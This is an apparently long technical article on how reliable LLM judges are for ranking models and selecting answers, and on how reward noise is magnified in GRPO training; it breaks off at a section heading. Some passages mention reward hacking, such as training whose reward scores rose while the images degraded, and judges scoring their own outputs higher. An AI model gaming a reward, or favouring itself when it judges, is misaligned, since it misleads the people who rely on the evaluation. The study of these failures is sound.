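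This formula does not include the number of prompts. On MT-Bench, system variance was 0.044, and the measured ceiling of 0.600 implies a judge-by-system variance of about 0.029. With one judge, the coefficient is 0.46 for 30 prompts and about 0.54 for the benchmark's full 80, and it cannot exceed 0.60 however many prompts are used. Averaging two judges halves the judge-by-system term, which raises the ceiling to 0.75.

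The ceiling depends on which judges are included. Six of Anand's nine judges were current models, three sizes from each of two companies. The others were a deliberately weak model, an old one, and a duplicate of one of the six running through a different provider. Anand included these three to study how judges vary, and treats the results from the six as the main ones because a team would realistically choose from those models.

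| Prompts | Ceiling, nine judges | Ceiling, six current judges | Judges needed for 0.8, from the nine | Judges needed for 0.8, from the six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 | 3 |
| Screened set | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 | 1 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 | 1 |

The last two columns assume 30 prompts and three calls per judge. A conventional threshold for acceptable reliability is 0.8. With current judges, only MT-Bench falls below 0.8, and the 95% interval for its ceiling runs from 0.68 to 0.87. The Arena-Hard figures are based on only 17 prompts.

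Human raters face the same limit. Across 16 summarisation systems, Anand found that rater-by-system variance was 0.07 to 0.13 times the system variance for language-model judges, 0.34 times for experts and 0.67 times for crowd workers. The formula puts the ceiling at about 0.75 for a single expert and about 0.9 for a single language-model judge.

Differences between systems made up only 4.1% to 4.5% of the total variance in scores on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2. This small share does not necessarily make rankings unreliable, because much of the remaining variance can come from prompt difficulty and judge strictness, which do not affect a ranking. A more serious problem is that over half of MT-Bench's system variance came from the three prompt configurations rather than from the models. If only differences between models count as signal, the nine-judge ceiling falls from 0.600 to 0.404.

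The ceiling can be low even when judges agree on the order. If one judge gives three systems 2, 3 and 4 and another gives them 1, 3 and 5, the order is the same, but the difference in spread still counts as judge-by-system variance. This is one reason a judge with a modest ceiling can still match a human ranking well.

### The smallest difference a leaderboard can detect

The same error term shows how far apart two systems' averages must be before the gap is unlikely to be measurement error:

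smallest detectable difference = 1.96 × √(2 × relative error)

The 2 is there because both averages contain error. On a five-point scale, the result with 30 prompts, one judge and one call ranged from 0.58 points on AlpacaEval 2 to 1.24 on the screened set. With MT-Bench's full 80 prompts, it was 0.54, or about one point on the benchmark's own 1-to-10 scale. Anand found 17 published papers that reported improvements on MT-Bench. Their median gain was 0.17 points on the five-point scale, and none exceeded 0.54.

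Those thresholds come from all nine judges and a general scoring rubric, so they are probably too high for a good current judge. They also treat the choice of judge as random, so a gap has to be large enough to still hold with a different judge. By that standard, confidence intervals that account only for the choice of prompts were 1.3 to 2.8 times too narrow.

### Better instructions and pairwise comparison

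A team can raise the ceiling without adding judges. Anand reran MT-Bench with its original instructions, ten-point scale and reference answers instead of the general rubric. On the 38 systems, 33 prompts and eight judges common to both versions, the ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798 (which matches the six-judge figure above by coincidence). The number of judges needed for a coefficient of 0.8 fell from 18 to 3.

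Pairwise comparison raised the ceiling further. In a smaller experiment, four judges compared 12 systems with a fixed model, GPT-4o mini, on 24 prompts. Each judge made every comparison twice in each order. With the two orders averaged, the ceiling was 0.986, with an interval from 0.934 to 1. The systems ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to much newer models, which makes them easier to rank. Without the 2023 models, the ceiling still stayed above 0.95. The judges agreed far more on which of two answers was better than on what score an answer deserved.

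The order of the answers matters more in this format. The advantage of appearing first averaged 8.6 points but reached 25 for one system. Even the average is larger than the median gain of 7.0 points in 53 published win-rate comparisons that Anand collected. With both orders averaged, one judge and 500 prompts can still detect only gaps of about 10 points or more, and 37 of the 53 published gains fell below the detection threshold for the relevant number of prompts. A ceiling near 1 means that more prompts keep helping, but many are needed because each win-or-lose verdict carries little information.

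Gera and colleagues' *JuStRank* found nearly the opposite about formats. Comparing each model with a fixed one gave an average tau of 0.71 with the human ranking, while scoring from 0 to 100 gave 0.75. Both results can be right, because Anand measured how well judges agree with each other, and *JuStRank* measured how well they agree with people. On the summarisation systems, Anand found that going from one judge and 10 texts to nine judges and 50 texts raised the coefficient from 0.71 to 0.96, but raised tau with the experts' ranking only from 0.60 to 0.71.

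### Rotating the judges

Having several judges score every answer multiplies the number of judge calls. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) proposes rotating the judges instead, so that judge 1 scores the answer to prompt 1, judge 2 scores the answer to prompt 2, and so on around the panel. Each answer then needs only one call.

Their analysis splits each of a model's scores into five parts:

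score = model's average + prompt effect + response effect + judge bias + residual

A judge's bias on a model is how far the judge's average score for that model lies above or below the panel's average. By definition the biases add to zero, so they cancel if every judge scores the same number of answers. Suppose three judges have biases of +0.6, −0.1 and −0.5, and each scores 10 of 30 answers. The biases contribute 6 − 1 − 5 = 0 to the total. If the first judge scored all 30, the model's average would be 0.6 too high.

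Zhu and colleagues compare rotation with two alternatives that use the same number of calls. With n prompts, B calls per prompt and K judges in the panel, the variance left in a model's average, apart from the choice of prompts, is:

- every judge scores every response: (K × response variance + residual variance) / (n × B)
- a random judge scores each response: (response variance + judge variance + residual variance) / (n × B)
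- judges rotate: (response variance + residual variance) / (n × B)

Using every judge on every response also cancels the biases, but the same number of calls then covers fewer responses, so more of the random variation between responses remains. Random assignment covers as many responses as rotation, but the biases remain as noise.

Three models each held ten separate conversations on each of MT-Bench's 80 questions, and five judges scored every conversation, giving 12,000 scores. Individual judges ranked the models differently. Qwen 2.5 7B gave itself the top score, 8.02, and GPT-5.2 7.91, while GPT-5.2 gave itself 8.67 and Qwen 6.10. In repeated small samples from these scores, rotating judges cut the variance by about 30% to 35% compared with choosing them at random, at five calls per question. The formulas predicted these results closely, but the predictions used variances from the same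 scores, so the match confirms the algebra rather than the accuracy of the rankings. The test did not compare the rankings with human votes.

Rotation removes each judge's departure from the panel average, but any bias in that average remains. Three of the five judges were also among the models being tested, so a fifth of each one's favouritism towards itself stays in its score. If the five judges are treated as a sample from a larger population of judges, rotation divides the judge-by-system variance by five instead of removing it. Even so, with Anand's nine-judge figures for MT-Bench, rotating five judges over 80 prompts would give a coefficient of about 0.76, compared with 0.54 for one judge making the same number of calls. It helps to give each prompt to the same judge for every model, because that judge's strictness on the prompt then cancels when the models are compared.

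### Planning with the total-evaluation-error framework

The wording of the judge's instructions and the temperature setting also affect scores. Messing groups these with prompts, judges and repeated calls as sources of error in a framework called total evaluation error. A team first runs a small pilot to estimate how much error each source contributes (the G study), then uses those estimates to find the best design for its budget (the D study).

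In the safety study, which had three judges and 141 answers, moving from one judge and one wording to three of each cut the standard error by 49% but required nine times as many judge calls. The full design, with five wordings and eight repeats, required 120 times as many calls as the simplest one and cut the error by only another 3%. Nominal 95% intervals that ignored variation between wordings and judges were much too narrow. They contained the true value 80% of the time in the safety study and 49% of the time in a study that rated political ideology, compared with 93% in both studies for intervals that included this variation. Adding prompts makes the problem worse, because it narrows the interval without reducing the error from the choice of judge.

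Unmeasured variation also lets developers inflate their results. In a simulation based on the ideology data, a developer who tried ten configurations and reported the best one gained 0.26 points on a five-point scale with no real improvement. Averaging over three judges and five wordings cut that gain by 46%.

Messing does not model the interaction between judges and the models under test. The framework can therefore show how precise one model's average is, but it can't detect a limit on how reliably judges rank models that arises because they favour different ones.

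### Models that are close together

Tests against Chatbot Arena usually include models of very different ability, which are easy to rank. In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) recalculated tau using only pairs of models with close benchmark scores. The table gives their results as the approximate share of pairs in the same order as the human ranking. Guessing would give 50%.

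| Gap between the two models' scores | AlpacaEval 2 (adjusted for length) | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 93% | 89% |
| Under 10 points | 87% | 74% |
| Under 5 points | 76% | 66% |
| Under 2 points | 60% | 60% |

Recent papers report improvements of about two points on these benchmarks. On MT-Bench, the share falls from 89% for all pairs to 67% for pairs less than half a point apart, and a gap of that size is also a typical reported gain. Some of the decline is unavoidable because the human ranking has errors of its own and two close models may be equally good for practical purposes.

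Anand found the same pattern without using human votes. When the comparison included only ten current frontier models, differences between systems accounted for 2.8% of the variance on MT-Bench, 1.9% on the screened set, and 15.7% on Arena-Hard. Neighbours in the true top ten differed by only about 0.01 points on average. A single judge would put them in the wrong order 45% to 49% of the time, and three judges would do barely better. A user who chose the worse of two such models would lose almost nothing, but a leaderboard still gives them different ranks.

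Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *MÖVE*, calculated confidence intervals for 39 models on a German public-sector benchmark that combines judges with other metrics. Depending on the task, only 2.6% to 18.4% of pairs of models next to each other in the ranking had intervals that did not overlap. In question answering, the top model was indistinguishable from 15 others. This test is stricter than necessary, since two intervals can overlap even when a direct comparison on the same prompts would show a clear difference. But the intervals don't account for the choice of judge, and scores for the same answer varied two to four times as much between judges as between repeated runs of one judge. Dalerci and colleagues recommend reading most of their rankings as broad tiers.

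That advice also applies to other leaderboards. A gap of more than ten points on AlpacaEval 2 is strong evidence that people would prefer the higher-scoring model, since the leaderboard matches the human order for more than 93% of pairs that far apart. At two points, it does only slightly better than chance, so a team that needs to know which of two such close models people prefer should collect human votes comparing them directly.

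## Why can a judge that ranks models well still choose poorly between two answers?

A judge that is only slightly better than chance on single answers can still rank models reliably when its scores are averaged over hundreds of prompts. Developers can overlook this weakness because they commonly check a judge by correlating its scores with reference scores across a whole dataset, and that correlation also rises when the judge recognises which prompts tend to get good answers.

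Suppose model A writes the better answer to every prompt, and the judge prefers A's answer 55% of the time, with independent errors. Over 500 prompts, the judge should prefer A's answer about 275 times, with a standard deviation of 11, so it ranks A first about 99% of the time. When the same judge chooses between the two answers to a single prompt, it still picks the worse one 45% of the time.

A good ranking also reveals little about the kind of mistakes a judge makes. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* compared its five judges with simulated ones that agreed with voters just as often on single contests but made their mistakes at random. Each real judge matched the human ranking about as well as the simulated judges did, so with nine systems the ranking could not show whether the real mistakes followed a pattern. Some patterns do not harm a ranking, such as marking every model down,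 which *Judging the Judges* (2024) compares to a very strict teacher's grading.

### Agreement about prompts and agreement about answers

In 1950 William Robinson showed that a correlation between group averages, called an ecological correlation, can be misleading evidence about individuals. In the 1930 US census, states with a larger share of foreign-born residents tended to have less illiteracy, with a correlation of −0.53 (−0.46 after a later correction). Across individuals the correlation was +0.12, so immigrants were slightly more likely to be illiterate. The signs differed because immigrants tended to settle in states where the native-born population was more literate.

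For a judge, each group is the set of answers to one prompt. Almost all models answer the same easy prompts well and the same hard prompts badly. If a judge gives high scores to every answer to an easy prompt and low scores to every answer to a hard one, its scores will correlate with true quality, even if it cannot tell which of two answers to the same prompt is better.

To separate the two kinds of agreement, write each score as the average for its prompt plus a deviation from that average. Do this for the judge's scores and for the reference scores, which are human ratings or whatever else stands in for true quality. The deviations for each prompt add up to zero, so the cross terms vanish and two parts remain:

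covariance of scores = covariance of prompt averages + covariance of deviations

Dividing by the standard deviations of the two sets of scores gives the pooled correlation, which is the correlation across all answers to all prompts:

pooled correlation = r_between × √(B_judge × B_reference) + r_within × √(W_judge × W_reference)

B is the share of the variance between prompts, and W is the share within them. The correlation of the prompt averages is r_between, and the correlation of the deviations from those averages is r_within. Only r_within matters for choosing between answers to one prompt.

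Suppose 80% of the variance in both the judge's scores and the reference scores lies between prompts. A judge with an r_between of 0.59 and an r_within of 0 chooses at random between answers to a prompt, while a judge with an r_between of 0.34 and an r_within of 1 always chooses the best one. Both have a pooled correlation of 0.47. Landesberg sketches a proof that, in general, any pooled correlation between 0 and 1 is compatible with any quality of selection.

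### Earlier evidence from translation and summarisation

Researchers in machine translation met this problem long before anyone used language models as judges. BLEU, a metric from 2002, scores a translation by the word sequences it shares with a human translation. ROUGE, from 2004, does much the same for summaries. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) reports that the creators of both metrics first validated them only on whole systems, not on single texts.

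*On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (Wei, 2019) reports that BLEU's correlation with human ratings was above 0.9 across systems translating into English but below 0.5 across single sentences. A sentence with a very high BLEU score is usually a good translation, which is enough to make better systems score higher on average. But BLEU gives bad and average translations similar scores, and it occasionally gives a good translation a low score because it uses different words from the reference. In Wei's examples, a good paraphrase about two factories closing scored 0.07, while a two-word sentence with a name left in Chinese scored 0.71.

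*The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) reports the same pattern in question answering. A version of ROUGE tracked human judgments well across systems, but its correlation with them across one system's answers was 0.31. Of 1,455 distinct answers, 56% were correct but scored below 0.5. The paper also describes a summarisation competition in which developers tuned their systems to ROUGE. The systems eventually matched human-written summaries on ROUGE but hardly improved in human evaluations.

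These sentence-level figures still involve comparing answers to different questions or translations of different sentences. *Ties Matter* (2023) distinguishes pooling all translations from grouping them by source sentence. Grouping means computing the correlation separately for each sentence and then averaging the results. Some newer tests of judges, including *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), also group by prompt.

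How translations are grouped makes a large difference to how well metrics agree with expert ratings. *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* (Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues, 2024) compared the two on English-to-German translations. The last column covers only sentences that every system translated without a major error.

| Metric | All translations pooled | Same source sentence | Same source, good translations only |
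|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| COMET | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| xCOMET-XL | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| GEMBA-MQM | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.37 |

COMET and xCOMET-XL are trained metrics, and GEMBA-MQM is a GPT-4 judge. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that trained metrics lose accuracy here because they learn to rate one translation at a time, not to compare alternatives. BLEU improves when translations are grouped, perhaps because it was designed to compare translations of the same text. Part of the drop in the last column is unavoidable because experts often gave the good translations identical scores.

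An extreme case in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025) is a metric that takes only the source sentence as input, so it gives every translation of that sentence the same score. Its pooled correlation with expert ratings was 0.26, compared with 0.15 for BLEU, but its correlation within sentences was zero.

Easy comparisons can inflate agreement about systems too. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) found that Kendall's tau between ROUGE and human rankings was 0.45 on one set of summarisation systems and 0.73 on another. When only pairs of systems less than half a ROUGE point apart, a typical published improvement, were kept, tau fell to 0.08 and 0 respectively. The exact values are uncertain because the human ratings were noisy and the first set had only about 24 such pairs. Xu and colleagues'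 results for language-model judges on chat leaderboards show the same drop.

### A best-of-four test on 5,000 prompts

Landesberg applied the distinction to a language-model judge. Each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena had four candidate answers. Two came from Llama 3.3 70B with the same instructions, one from that model with different instructions, and one from the larger Llama 3.1 405B. The judge scored each answer from 0 to 100, and the highest-scoring answer was selected, with ties broken at random.

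| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Pooled correlation with the reference scores | 0.47 |
| Within-prompt correlation | 0.27 |
| Pairs of answers with identical judge scores | 67% |
| Better answer preferred, leaving out ties | 68% |
| Better answer preferred, counting a tie as half right | 55% |
| Best of the four chosen (25% by chance) | 32% |
| Recovery | 21% |

Recovery is the judge's gain over random choice as a share of the gain from perfect selection. Its 95% interval runs from 19% to 23%, so the judge was clearly better than chance but missed most of the available improvement.

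Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. With these shares, the formula above shows how little of the pooled correlation came from comparing answers:

within-prompt part = 0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19) = 0.06

The other 0.41 came from agreement about which prompts get good answers. A judge with this agreement but no ability to compare answers to the same prompt would still have a pooled correlation of 0.41.

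Similar scores can rank systems well when averaged over prompts. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) used what appear to be the same answers to rank the four systems and a fifth whose answers were deliberately bad. The judge's raw averages put 91% of pairs of systems in the right order. Four of the ten pairs were easy because they included the bad system, but another pair compared two copies of the same system, so getting its order right was close to chance.

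### How much of the problem is ties?

Landesberg's judge used only about 20 different scores. A true difference of 10 points between two answers changed its score by an average of 1.8 points, so it often gave the same score to answers that differed in quality. It tied 67% of pairs, while only 16% had identical reference scores. Some judges bunch their scores more than others. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) had judges score attempted solutions to research-level mathematics problems on a scale of 1 to 10. Two Qwen3 judges gave mostly scores near 10, while two GPT-OSS judges used much of the scale.

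Ties explain only part of the low recovery. If there were no ties and scores followed normal distributions, recovery would equal the within-prompt correlation. With four candidates, the answer with the highest judge score is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean on the judge's scale. Its expected quality is 1.03 times the correlation, in standard deviations above the mean, while perfect selection would achieve 1.03. A correlation of 0.27 would therefore give a recovery of 27%, only six points more than the actual 21%. This comparison understates the effect of coarse scoring, which also lowers the correlation, but it suggests that the judge's scores were only weakly related to answer quality within a prompt.

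Breaking ties doesn't supply the missing information. On 500 prompts, Landesberg had the judge score each answer five times and averaged the scores. The share of prompts with a tie for first place fell from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%.

### Easy answers and better judges

The dataset also includes a deliberately bad answer to each prompt. When Landesberg added these answers to the test, the pooled correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery rose from 21% to 67%. Both rose because the test now included easier pairs, not because the judge had improved. When a bad answer was paired with an ordinary one, the judge agreed with the reference 98% of the time. Best-of-n sampling with a competent model produces few such easy pairs, so a developer should test a judge on candidates as similar to one another as those it will face in use.

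Landesberg then tested five other judges on 500 of the prompts, again without the bad answers.

| Judge | Pooled correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Tied pairs | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 25% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 60% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 58% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 55% | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 61% | 19% |

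Every judge's pooled correlation is higher than its within-prompt correlation, but the best judge still selected well, so judges do not inevitably select poorly. The pooled correlation also put these five judges in the same order as recovery did, while the within-prompt correlation did not. The pooled correlation may be a reasonable way to compare judges on a fixed set of prompts and answers. However, it is a poor guide to how much any one judge will improve a selection, and its values can't be compared across datasets with different mixes of prompts.

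The within-prompt correlation doesn't fully predict recovery either. In smaller tests on two other datasets, the correlation was 0.63 on RewardBench 2 and 0.62 on HelpSteer2, but recovery was 87% on RewardBench 2 and 50% on HelpSteer2. RewardBench 2 had four candidates per prompt and HelpSteer2 had two, and their reference labels also differed. A developer who has reference labels should measure recovery directly, with the number of candidates the application will use.

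### Why calibration does not help

Developers often correct a judge's scores by calibrating them against a small set of reference scores. The standard method, isotonic regression, fits a curve that maps judge scores to reference scores and never falls as the judge's score rises. If answers with a judge score of 90 usually have a reference score of 75, the curve maps 90 to 75.

Calibration works well for averages. Landesberg and Narayan computed 95% confidence intervals for each system's average quality. Intervals based on the judge's raw scores never contained the true value, while those based on calibrated scores contained it about 95% of the time.

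Isotonic calibration adjusts scores with a curve that never falls, so it cannot move a lower-scored answer above a higher-scored one to correct a wrong choice. Across the five judges, it raised the pooled correlation by an average of 23% but lowered recovery by 0.3 percentage points. A version that also accounted for answer length could change the order, and it raised the pooled correlation by 38% and recovery by 2.6 points, mostly by breaking ties. Among pairs without ties, however, agreement with the reference fell by 3.7 points.

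Landesberg also tried sending uncertain cases to the reference evaluator. The gap between the judge's top two scores was no use as a sign of uncertainty because it was almost always zero. Asking the judge for a 95% confidence interval with each score worked better. When the reference evaluator could check a quarter of the prompts, choosing those with the widest intervals captured 26% of the possible benefit over checking prompts at random, compared with 5% when choosing by the gap.

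### Where the reference scores came from

Landesberg says only that the reference scores are labels supplied with the dataset, and names GPT-5 as the judge in the main test. Landesberg and Narayan's dataset has the same five sources of answers and nearly the same number of prompts, but there GPT-5 supplied the reference scores and the much cheaper GPT-4.1 nano was the judge. If the two datasets are the same, recovery measures how well a judge finds the answers that GPT-5 rates highly, which may not be the ones people prefer. GPT-5.2's strong result could then come partly from scoring answers much as GPT-5 does. GPT-5 also scored each answer only once, with some randomness, so even a perfect judge would have fallen short of 100%.

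It is also doubtful that GPT-5 was the judge in the main test, because two sets of scores from the same model should correlate much more strongly than 0.47. When Landesberg compared GPT-4.1 nano with GPT-5.2, the pooled correlation was 0.49 and the within-prompt correlation was 0.29, almost the same as in the main test. In a small test of pairwise judging, GPT-5 recovered 80% with ordinary scores. The main results may therefore come from GPT-4.1 nano's stored scores, though neither paper confirms this. If they do, the 21% describes a small, cheap model. The gap between the two correlations would remain, since all five other judges show it.

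A test on 512 mathematics problems, with 32 answers each, avoids these doubts because the reference is whether the answer is correct. The pooled correlation was 0.38 and the within-prompt correlation was 0.30. The two are closer here because 70% of the variance in correctness lies within prompts, so agreement about which problems are hard contributes less to the pooled correlation. Selection was still poor, with a recovery of 30%.

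### Does pairwise comparison help?

If a judge often gives two answers the same score, an obvious remedy is to show it both and ask which is better. Landesberg tried this with GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs and let it declare a tie.

| Method, choosing between two answers | Tied pairs | Better answer preferred, counting a tie as half right | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 60% | 61% | 21% |
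| Direct comparison | 4% | 81% | 61% |

In 3,662 pairs, the two answers tied when scored separately, but one was better according to the reference. Direct comparison picked a winner in 98% of these pairs, and the winner was the better answer 79% of the time. Accuracy was 66% when the two answers were close in quality and 94% when they were far apart. Both recovery figures are higher because 500 of the 7,000 pairs include a deliberately bad answer.

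How strongly the result supports pairwise judging depends on which model produced the separate scores. If it was GPT-4.1 nano, the table compares a weak model scoring answers separately with a strong model judging them in pairs, and some of the improvement comes from using a stronger model.

A stricter test gave the opposite result. For each prompt with four candidate answers, the same judge either scored each answer separately, in four calls, or compared every pair, in six. A third version used only four of the six comparisons.

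| Judge | Prompts | Recovery, separate scores | Recovery, all six comparisons | Recovery, four comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100 | 26% | 12% | 15% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 80% | 69% | 73% |

Comparing every pair also used more than twice as many tokens (the units of text that determine the cost of a call). Landesberg concludes that direct comparison helps only when the judge's verdicts on pairs are accurate enough. The samples are small, so they are weak evidence that pairwise judging is worse in general, but they show that success with two candidates may not carry over to four. An earlier attempt with four candidates raised recovery from 21% to 51%, but almost none of its prompts had all six comparisons. A team should test both methods on its own task with the same judge and budget.

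### Choosing between one model's answers

In most of these tests, the candidates came from different systems, whereas best-of-n sampling usually draws them from a single model. Landesberg tested the single-model case on only 24 prompts. Llama 3.3 70B wrote four answers to each, GPT-4.1 mini judged them, and GPT-5.2 supplied the reference scores.

The pooled correlation was 0.70, which most teams would consider good, but the within-prompt correlation was 0.29. The judge tied 69% of pairs, and recovery was 2%, compared with 44% for the same judge when the candidates came from different systems. Generalizability theory predicts a drop, but the two tests used different reference scores, and 24 prompts are too few to estimate its size.

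Landesberg tested only selection from finished answers and did not train a model on the judge's scores. A judge with a weak within-prompt signal should make a poor reward for reinforcement learning too, but Landesberg presents this as an analogy, not a finding.

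## What does an optimiser use in a reward?

Best-of-n sampling uses a reward model's scores only to pick the highest-scoring response to a prompt. Reinforcement learning uses the scores of every response in a group, and the gaps between them affect how fast the policy changes. A reward model can therefore be ideal for best-of-n sampling but nearly useless for reinforcement learning.

### Best-of-n uses only the top of the order

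In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n responses and the user receives the one an evaluator scores highest. If eight responses score 9, 8, 8, 7, 7, 7, 6 and 4, the user receives the one that scored 9, and any mistakes in the order of the other seven make no difference. Dividing every score by 1,000 makes no difference either, as long as rounding doesn't create ties. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model that orders every pair of responses correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, however close together its scores are.

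Mistakes at the top matter more as n grows, because a larger sample is more likely to include a response that the evaluator badly overrates. Suppose 1% of a model's responses are bad, but the evaluator scores them above all the others. The chance that at least one is among the candidates is 8% with eight candidates and 47% with 64. Whenever that happens, the user gets a bad response, even if the evaluator ranks all the others perfectly.

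### Advantages in a group of eight

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) and its variants are now a standard part of training language models, according to *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026). Once the evaluator has scored a group of responses to one prompt, GRPO converts each reward into an advantage. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the formula:

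advantage of a response = (its reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

GRPO makes every token of a response more likely if the response's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. It also limits how far one update can move the policy and penalises drift from a reference model.

The table applies the formula to the eight scores above. Their mean is 7. The squared differences from the mean add up to 16, so the variance is 16/8 = 2 and the standard deviation is 1.41. The last two columns assume the evaluator only passes or fails each response, with a pass mark of 5.

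| Response | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage | Pass-or-fail reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 1.41 | 1 | 0.38 |
| B | 8 | 1 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.38 |
| C | 8 | 1 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.38 |
| D | 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.38 |
| E | 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.38 |
| F | 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.38 |
| G | 6 | −1 | −0.71 | 1 | 0.38 |
| H | 4 | −3 | −2.12 | 0 | −2.65 |

With the full scores, training pushes the policy most strongly away from H. It also makes responses like A, B and C more likely, and the three average responses have no direct effect.

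If the prompt had been harder and every response had scored three points lower, the mean would have fallen from 7 to 4, but each difference from the mean and all eight advantages would have stayed the same. The prompt and judge-by-prompt effects from generalizability theory cancel in this way.

Other algorithms share this property. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) compares each reward with the average of the other rewards in the group. Response A's reward is 2.29 above the average of the other seven, which is 6.71. Bay and Yearick show that subtracting the full group mean always gives (G − 1)/G times the RLOO value, where G is the group size. Here that is 7/8 of 2.29, or 2, as in the table. More generally, *MMR1* (2025) notes that subtracting any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves the expected update unchanged. This is because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to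 1, so a policy can't make them all more likely at once.

Agreement about which prompts are hard therefore contributes nothing to these updates, although it produced most of the pooled correlation in Landesberg's main test. If a judge could tell only which prompts are hard, and its scores also contained random noise, the advantages would be random.

Subtracting the group mean also removes part of a verifier's error. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of verifier errors, explains that if a verifier accepts wrong answers at a constant random rate, the subtraction cancels that constant. Random errors still shrink the average reward gap between right and wrong answers.

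### Ties and uniform groups

In the pass-or-fail columns, A and G get the same advantage, although A scored 9 and G scored 6 on the finer scale. *PAPO* (2026) describes the same problem in mathematics, where a rigorous derivation and a lucky guess get the same advantage if both reach the correct answer.

As in the earlier example of eight equal rewards, a uniform group contributes nothing to the reward part of the update. For rewards of 0 and 1, Bay and Yearick prove that a GRPO update on one prompt has two factors. One is the direction that makes the correct responses more likely and the incorrect ones less likely. The other is the standard deviation of the rewards:

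standard deviation = √(k × (G − k)) / G

Here k is the number of correct responses. In a group of eight, this factor is 0.5 when four are correct, 0.33 when one or seven are correct, and zero when none or all are correct.

If the policy solves a problem with probability p, the chance that a group of G responses is uniform (all correct or all wrong) is p^G + (1 − p)^G. With eight responses, it is under 1% when p is 50%, but 43% when p is 90% and 66% when p is 5%. Bay and Yearick applied this formula to 215,608 mathematics problems, using the success rate of Llama 3.1 8B over 64 attempts at each. On average, 44% of groups of eight would be uniform. Groups of 64 would lower this to 17%. The share can also rise as the policy improves, as it did in PAPO's training run, from about 40% to 69%.

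A variant called DAPO discards uniform groups and samples others in their place. This keeps groups without a signal out of the updates but requires generating more responses. It can't recover differences that the evaluator failed to detect. If a coarse judge gives the same score to eight responses of different quality, DAPO discards a prompt that could have provided a useful signal with a better judge.

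### Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges noise

Suppose eight responses to another prompt are equally good, and a reward model gives them 7.02, 7.01, 7.01, 7.00, 7.00, 7.00, 6.99 and 6.97. The differences are noise, and are a hundredth the size of those in the table. But the standard deviation is also a hundredth the size, so dividing by it gives the same advantages, from 1.41 down to −2.12. The noise therefore pushes the policy as strongly as real differences in quality would. DAPO's filter doesn't remove this prompt, because the rewards are not exactly equal.

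*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) analyses this by treating each reward as true quality plus noise. After the division, every group has the same total variance in its advantages. The share that reflects real differences is:

signal share = variance of true quality / (variance of true quality + variance of noise)

This is the generalizability coefficient for choosing between responses to that prompt. Suppose the noise variance is 0.5 on each of two prompts, while the variance of true quality is 2 on one and 0.01 on the other. The signal shares are then 80% and 2%. With the division, both prompts count equally, and signal makes up 41% of the combined variance in advantages. Without it, the prompt with larger differences in quality counts for more, and signal makes up 67%.

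An experiment in the same paper fits this analysis. Llama 3.1 8B, trained with GRPO and a reward model, won 57.0% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 with the division and 61.2% without it. On mathematics problems with exact rewards of 0 and 1, dropping the division made little difference. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) reports that dropping the division also raised scores, by 0.06 on average, when training the same model to express its uncertainty faithfully.

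*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) had already proposed dropping the division, in a variant called Dr. GRPO, for a different reason. The divisor is small when nearly all the answers to a prompt are right or nearly all are wrong, so the division gives those prompts extra weight. In a group of eight answers, it multiplies the weight of a prompt with one correct answer by about 1.5 times as much as that of a prompt with four.

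That extra weight can be useful if the rewards are accurate, since a single correct answer to a hard problem is worth learning from. Bay and Yearick simulated training on 6,000 prompts, with a separate one-parameter policy for each. On the quarter of prompts that were initially hardest, the success rate reached 99% with the division and 88% without it. The simulation leaves out whatever a real model carries over from one prompt to another, but it suggests that the division helps more with an exact verifier than with a noisy reward model.

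Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call the enlarged noise an "illusory advantage". They found it in image generation, where reward models gave similar images nearly identical scores. As training continued, the scores kept rising while the images became unnaturally dark or oversaturated. They instead compare every pair of images in a group and use each image's win rate as its reward, which made training more stable. They attribute this partly to the wider spread of win rates. But forced choices between equally good images can also spread out the win rates, so a wide spread doesn't prove that the images differ in quality. The method should help mainly where the model compares pairs more accurately than it scores single images.

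### Why the size of the gaps matters

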